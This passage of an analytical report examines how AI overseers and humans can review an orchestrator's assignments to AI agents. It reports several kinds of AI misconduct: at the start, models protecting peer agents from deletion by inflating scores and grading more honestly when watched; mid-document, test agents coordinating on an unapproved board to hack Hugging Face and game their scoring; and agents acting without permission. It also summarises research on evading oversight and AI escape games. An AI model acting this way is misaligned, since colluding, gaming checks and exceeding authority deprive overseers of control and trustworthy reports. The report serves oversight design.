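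Fortune (2026) reports that some models also graded more honestly when they believed people were watching. This makes the problem harder to detect, because an overseer could pass an announced inspection and then inflate scores in ordinary use. A few models openly refused to do the evaluation, which is inconvenient, but the company at least knows it wasn't done.

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) argue that the results may owe more to the structure of the experiment than to real cooperation among AIs, since the models may have recognised a simulation. The instructions are also unusual in that the model needs no permission and can't ask for clarification, so it can't check whether the company really wants to delete the system, as a careful employee probably would. In the standard version, the two agents also have the same model name,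 so a model that protects the other might be protecting its own kind.

The follow-up experiments address several of these objections. In one version, the researchers removed the unusual instructions. In another, they paired models from different families. In a third, they replaced the agent's files with a customer database, presumably to check whether models would rescue anything valuable. They also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use in practice.

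Other researchers repeated part of the original study with five of the models and found an effect in the same direction, though some of the rates differed a lot. They also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the models protected the human to a similar extent. This makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation. The models may simply tend to avoid giving scores that have drastic consequences. But they also showed some favouritism, since they treated agents with a good history more leniently.

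The most practical remedy for an overseer of assignments is to separate marking from its consequences. The overseer could mark each answer without knowing the pass mark, the agent's identity or what happens to agents that fail, while ordinary software calculates the average and applies the rule. In the invoice job, the overseer would report how many duplicate bills the agent paid, and the software would keep the agent on the list only if that number was within a fixed limit. An overseer that has worked with the agent before shouldn't have access to that history while it marks.

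A capable model may guess what the marks are for, so the company should still measure how often the overseer catches planted mistakes.

### Limited ability

An honest, strict and independent overseer can still fail because the problem is too hard for it. With SECCARD, for instance, detection of manipulated cards depended heavily on which model did the judging. Limited ability will matter more if companies upgrade their orchestrators faster than their overseers, or choose a cheap overseer.

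Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people were the less capable party. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or participants without it. So a reviewer can sometimes get useful help from a system it can't fully trust.

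Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each side. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into a probability of winning:

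overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, when the gap is 400 points.

The study measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The effect of general ability on skill at overseeing varied by game. In debates, where a judge decides which of two models is right, more capable judges did better on most question sets, but more capable debaters had no advantage. In a game about finding hidden flaws in programs, extra ability helped the models planting the flaws more than those looking for them. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a flawed program that ran properly, but they were no better at hiding the flaw.

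Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and its opponent. The head start is how many points higher an overseer would be rated than an opponent of equal general ability, because its side of the game is easier.

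| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |

A chain of overseers helps only if checking is easier than evading the check, and even then a few steps are enough. Otherwise, adding steps makes oversight worse.

In their own four games, with a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for nested oversight.

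| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI in a story from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much higher than the other rates, but a judge choosing between two debaters at random would also be right about half the time. The rates fall further when the gap is larger.

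These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because an orchestrator that misjudges an agent card isn't trying to outwit anyone. The games are also artificial. In the wargame, for example, another language model decides whether the AI escaped. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the relationship between the two sides' ratings may have changed since.

Engels and colleagues recommend giving an overseer tasks that favour it from the start, where extra ability helps the overseer a lot and its opponent very little. This supports asking the overseer narrow questions about an agent's record, because the answers are in the ledger however clever the orchestrator is. A broader question, such as whether a plan is the best way to divide a job among 40 agents, gets harder to answer as the orchestrator's plans become more sophisticated.

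A smaller overseer may also do well if its task is narrow. *Confirmation bias* (2025), another paper on scalable oversight, cites several cases in which feedback from a small specialised checker improved some aspect of a strong model's performance. A small model trained only to spot excessive permissions might be a better approver than a larger general one, though the company would have to test this on its own assignments.

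Some recent work tries to guarantee a limit on the reviewer's errors instead of making the reviewer smarter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that act in many steps. The protocol combines methods that make an agent more cautious with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate.

The company can set a conformal threshold using past assignments that it knows were bad. Suppose it has 99 of them, and the overseer gives each a suspicion score. The company sets the threshold so that only four of the 99 score below it, then blocks every new assignment that scores at or above it. If the next bad assignment is drawn from the same mix as the 99, the chance that it gets through is at most 5%.

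This works even with a weak overseer, but one that can barely tell good assignments from bad would have to block nearly all assignments to catch 95% of the bad ones. The company would at least see how many good assignments it was losing, and so learn that the overseer isn't good enough. The guarantee also stops holding if the mix of assignments changes, for instance when a new orchestrator starts making subtler mistakes than the old one.

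### Work that nobody assigned

Even a reviewer with none of these weaknesses can judge only the assignments it sees. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

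According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated test environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then worked together for days on ways to get the scoring system to accept the cheating.

The agents found joint projects on the board and took them up themselves. No orchestrator had assigned this work, so there was no assignment decision to review. An overseer reviewing the official assignments would have seen many agents, each with a test to complete in a separate environment, and could reasonably have approved every one.

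To catch this, a company has to trace the agents' actions back to their assignments. A task identifier like the one in AZOWL makes that possible, because any action without a valid identifier is suspect. If the agent that translates suppliers' letters starts reading the ledger, the company's software should block it and raise an alarm, even though its assignment was sound. The overseer should also treat a channel to other agents as a permission and ask whether the job requires it.

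## What stays with people when AI systems review AI assignments

An orchestrator needs an overseer because it can choose badly. But the overseer can also approve a bad choice, which suggests that it needs its own overseer, and so on endlessly. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) ask "who watches the watcher" when one AI agent guards a household's devices. A company can try to end this chain with a second overseer, a person, a fixed rule or an audit of a sample.

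A second overseer lets fewer bad assignments through, but it is also a fallible model. Suppose one overseer misses 20% of bad assignments, including the 5% that no available model would catch. If the overseers' other errors are independent, a second one cuts the misses to about 7% and a third to about 5.4%, but adding more can't cut them below 5%.

A fixed rule, such as one that stops any agent without a payment record from releasing money, involves no judgement, so nobody has to review its decisions one by one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permission rules as code, which an organisation can audit and verify mathematically before using them. But someone still has to decide what the rule should be, and it covers only the dangers that person foresaw. It would also let an agent with a forged payment record release money.

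Auditors can measure how often the overseer makes mistakes without checking every decision. If they examine 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals are bad. People can review 300 approvals, so the auditors needn't be AI systems. But an audit can't stop the assignments it examines, and if one in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one.

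A person can end the chain of AI reviews because a person can decide what the company wants and answer for the result. This settles who has the final say, but it doesn't make the decision correct, since a tired manager may well approve more bad assignments than a good model would.

### The case for leaving most reviews to AI

The argument for an AI overseer started from the premise that people can't review assignments as fast as agents make them. Suppose the invoice company's agents make 2,000 assignments a day, including those further down the delegation chains. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people, who could instead process the invoices themselves.

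Five minutes may also be too short. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it. Jenkins and colleagues expect some systems to have more interacting parts than a human analyst can reason about, so oversight may need help from AI.

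Without AI review, then, most assignments would realistically get no review. If 5% of the 2,000 daily assignments are bad, a person who studies 20 at random will see one bad assignment on average, while an AI overseer that catches only half of the 100 bad ones will stop 50. Even a mediocre overseer is worth having, provided it doesn't block too many good assignments.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

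Passi and Singh argue that it is not enough for companies to promise that a person will supervise AI agents, as they often do in response to worries about them. To oversee an agent, a person needs to know what it can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control how it behaves, and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention, because adding an approval prompt is easier than designing a usable account of an agent's work. But a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when the agent should be stopped. More reliable agents can even be harder to oversee, since people stop expecting mistakes.

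A computational biology laboratory tests AI agents on its ordinary work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A careless choice of agent can likewise go unnoticed when the result is good.

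Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could quickly check for errors with a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The plot is much easier to follow than a full log, but it can miss errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the program still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

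A user can prevent some mistakes by giving an agent detailed instructions, but this takes away part of the benefit of delegating. The laboratory's researchers also worried that very detailed instructions would solve the problem for the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions than with detailed ones, but the detailed version cost more to run.

Passi and Singh want to divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain what each control does, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Deployers should insist on access to logs and independent review before they adopt a system. They should also define in advance what counts as an incident, and decide who may halt an agent, revoke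 its credentials or demand a rerun. The people who do this need time and training, and their teams need a procedure for escalating problems.

These recommendations are sensible, but the fieldwork doesn't test whether they reduce failures. They also don't conflict much with the case for AI review, and on either view, one person who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day is not a safeguard. Passi and Singh believe human oversight will always be necessary and warn against relying on an agent's account of its own work, but the system they propose could still include a separate overseer that checks the agent's records.

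### Which decisions users want to keep

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper describes four kinds of oversight work.

1. Before delegating, developers set limits and standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
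2. They planned the work with the agent, which included splitting it into small parts and settling on an approach.
3. They occasionally watched the agent while it worked.
4. They reviewed the finished code.

Developers rarely watched agents in real time, perhaps because the small tasks they assigned finished quickly. They put more effort into dividing the work and setting its limits, two decisions an orchestrator would otherwise make. They seemed less concerned with choosing the model, and one developer assumed that another team had chosen it.

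Developers' reviews were often shallow. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or accepted code because it passed its tests. They skimmed the agent's explanations and tended to trust it most in areas they didn't know well. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence if the agents make the same errors. Developers did adjust their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

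Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at a much larger group in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Four of the 23 failure types are especially relevant to which decisions people want to keep.

| What the agent did | Reports |
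|---|---|
| Worked on things outside the task | 498 |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 |
| Asked for permission when it should have carried on | 81 |
| Created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power | 42 |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents failing to ask permission as about agents asking unnecessarily. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an annoying prompt, so this doesn't show that failing to ask is more common. Across all types of failure, the number of Reddit reports had almost no relationship with how many people in a follow-up survey had experienced each one.

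The survey is better evidence of what bothers users. Its 73 participants each rated five types of failure, and each type received between 14 and 17 ratings. They gave unnecessary requests an estimated severity of only 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered acting without permission and misusing sub-agents more serious and harder to notice. When an agent had exceeded its authority, a common remedy was to change its permissions.

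Neither study asked people directly which assignments they would keep for themselves. The results suggest that people want to decide what the job includes, which permanent actions an agent may take, and whether it may give power to other agents. The studies found little sign that people want to choose the agent for every small part. Participants in both studies were frequent users, many of them programmers, so office workers or consumers may want something different.

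### Which assignments should go to a person

Tomašev and colleagues would let an orchestrator reassign a failed task automatically if the task's effects are reversible. If the task is critical and its effects are permanent, the system should stop or turn to a person. They also want people involved when success is a matter of taste, such as designing an attractive logo, because past performance can't show what the client likes.

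The invoice company could apply the same principle before work begins. A person should decide whether a new outside firm may receive bank details, whether to raise a payment limit, and whether an agent may pass on its authority to pay. The overseer should also ask a person about any dispute with the orchestrator that the rules don't resolve. The finance director doesn't need to decide which of two proven agents should translate a letter.

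Sending every doubtful case to the director can make review worse, because people who receive constant warnings, most of them false, stop paying attention to them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this effect, called alarm fatigue, could lead overseers to approve requests by habit. They base this on research on alarms and haven't measured it in agent systems.

Suppose the director has two hours a day for reviews. Under a narrow rule, the director gets 12 requests a day, two of them bad, and has ten minutes for each. At that pace the director catches 80% of the bad ones, or 1.6 a day on average. Under a broader rule, the director gets 60 requests, three of them bad, and has only two minutes for each. If the director now catches 30% of the bad ones, that is 0.9 a day, so fewer bad assignments are stopped even though more are reviewed. The director also learns that approval is nearly always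 the right answer, since 57 of the 60 requests are fine.

The company should therefore work out how many requests the director can study properly, then write the rule to match that number. If there are more important cases than the director can study, the company needs more reviewers or fewer risky assignments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine tasks through without interruption and requiring a written justification when the system is uncertain. If nobody answers a request, the assignment should wait, because approval by default would reward the director for ignoring the queue.

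The wording of the request also matters. "Approve the assignment to the outside agent?" gives the director almost no information. A better request would include the facts that the outside agent has no payment record and is requesting the bank details of 1,200 suppliers, and that a specialist with 40,000 past payments is available. The director could then decide in a minute or two without reading the agents' messages, as long as the facts come from the company's records and not from the orchestrator's summary.

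No standard figure exists for how many agents one person can supervise. Researchers who study human managers call this number the span of control, and Tomašev and colleagues note that it varies with the goal and the field. A company can find its own limit by planting bad assignments in the reviewer's queue, as it would to test an AI overseer. If the reviewer catches a smaller share of them as the queue grows, the reviewer has too much to do.

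### Blame without control

Suppose the director approves 60 requests in a day, each showing only an agent's name and price. One of the agents leaks the suppliers' bank details. The company's log shows that the director approved the assignment, so the director takes the blame.

In a moral crumple zone, a person with little real control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the organisations that designed it. Tomašev and colleagues take the term from a 2019 work by Elish. It refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Passi and Singh also call people in this position "liability sponges".

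Jenkins and colleagues say that to oversee an agent effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The director in this example could refuse, but didn't know that the agent had no record or that a better agent was available. If the chief executive insists that all payments go out by five o'clock, the director may also have little practical authority to refuse.

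Much of the responsibility should then lie with whoever designed the request, set the workload or gave the orchestrator its priorities. A liability firebreak could create the same problem if it sent a risky decision back to a user without giving them the facts needed to make it. But the idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. If the director had the full comparison and enough time, and approved the outside agent anyway, the director deserves some of the blame.

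### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Under employment, it includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. Software already assigns jobs to people in ride-hailing and logistics, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress and worse working conditions.

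The employment entry protects human workers, so it doesn't cover the choice of an AI agent. The invoice company's orchestrator would probably fall under this entry if it gave disputed invoices to whichever clerk had handled similar ones fastest, but it would not if it gave them to the payments specialist, an AI agent. The Act doesn't appear to have a separate rule for one AI system assigning work to another.

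Such an assignment can still fall within the Act if it is part of a high-risk system. For example, if a recruitment system used an orchestrator to choose which agent screens job applications, the duty to allow human oversight would apply to that system, including what its agents do. But Jenkins and colleagues point out that the Act assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, and these roles are hard to match to a chain of agents, tools and models from different companies.

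The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

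Other laws apply whether a person or an AI system chose the agent. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that controls personal data must be able to show that it handles the data lawfully. This duty could cover the bank details of any suppliers who are self-employed, and the company would still have it even if its orchestrator had picked the outside firm.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January as guidance for organisations on deploying AI agents responsibly. According to FutureCIO, the framework asks organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, and to define important checkpoints that require human approval. It also warns that people may trust a system too much because it has worked well in the past, Fintech News Singapore reports. A company could make the choice of an outside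 agent one of these checkpoints, but the framework is a best-practice guide, so it creates no legal duty to do so.
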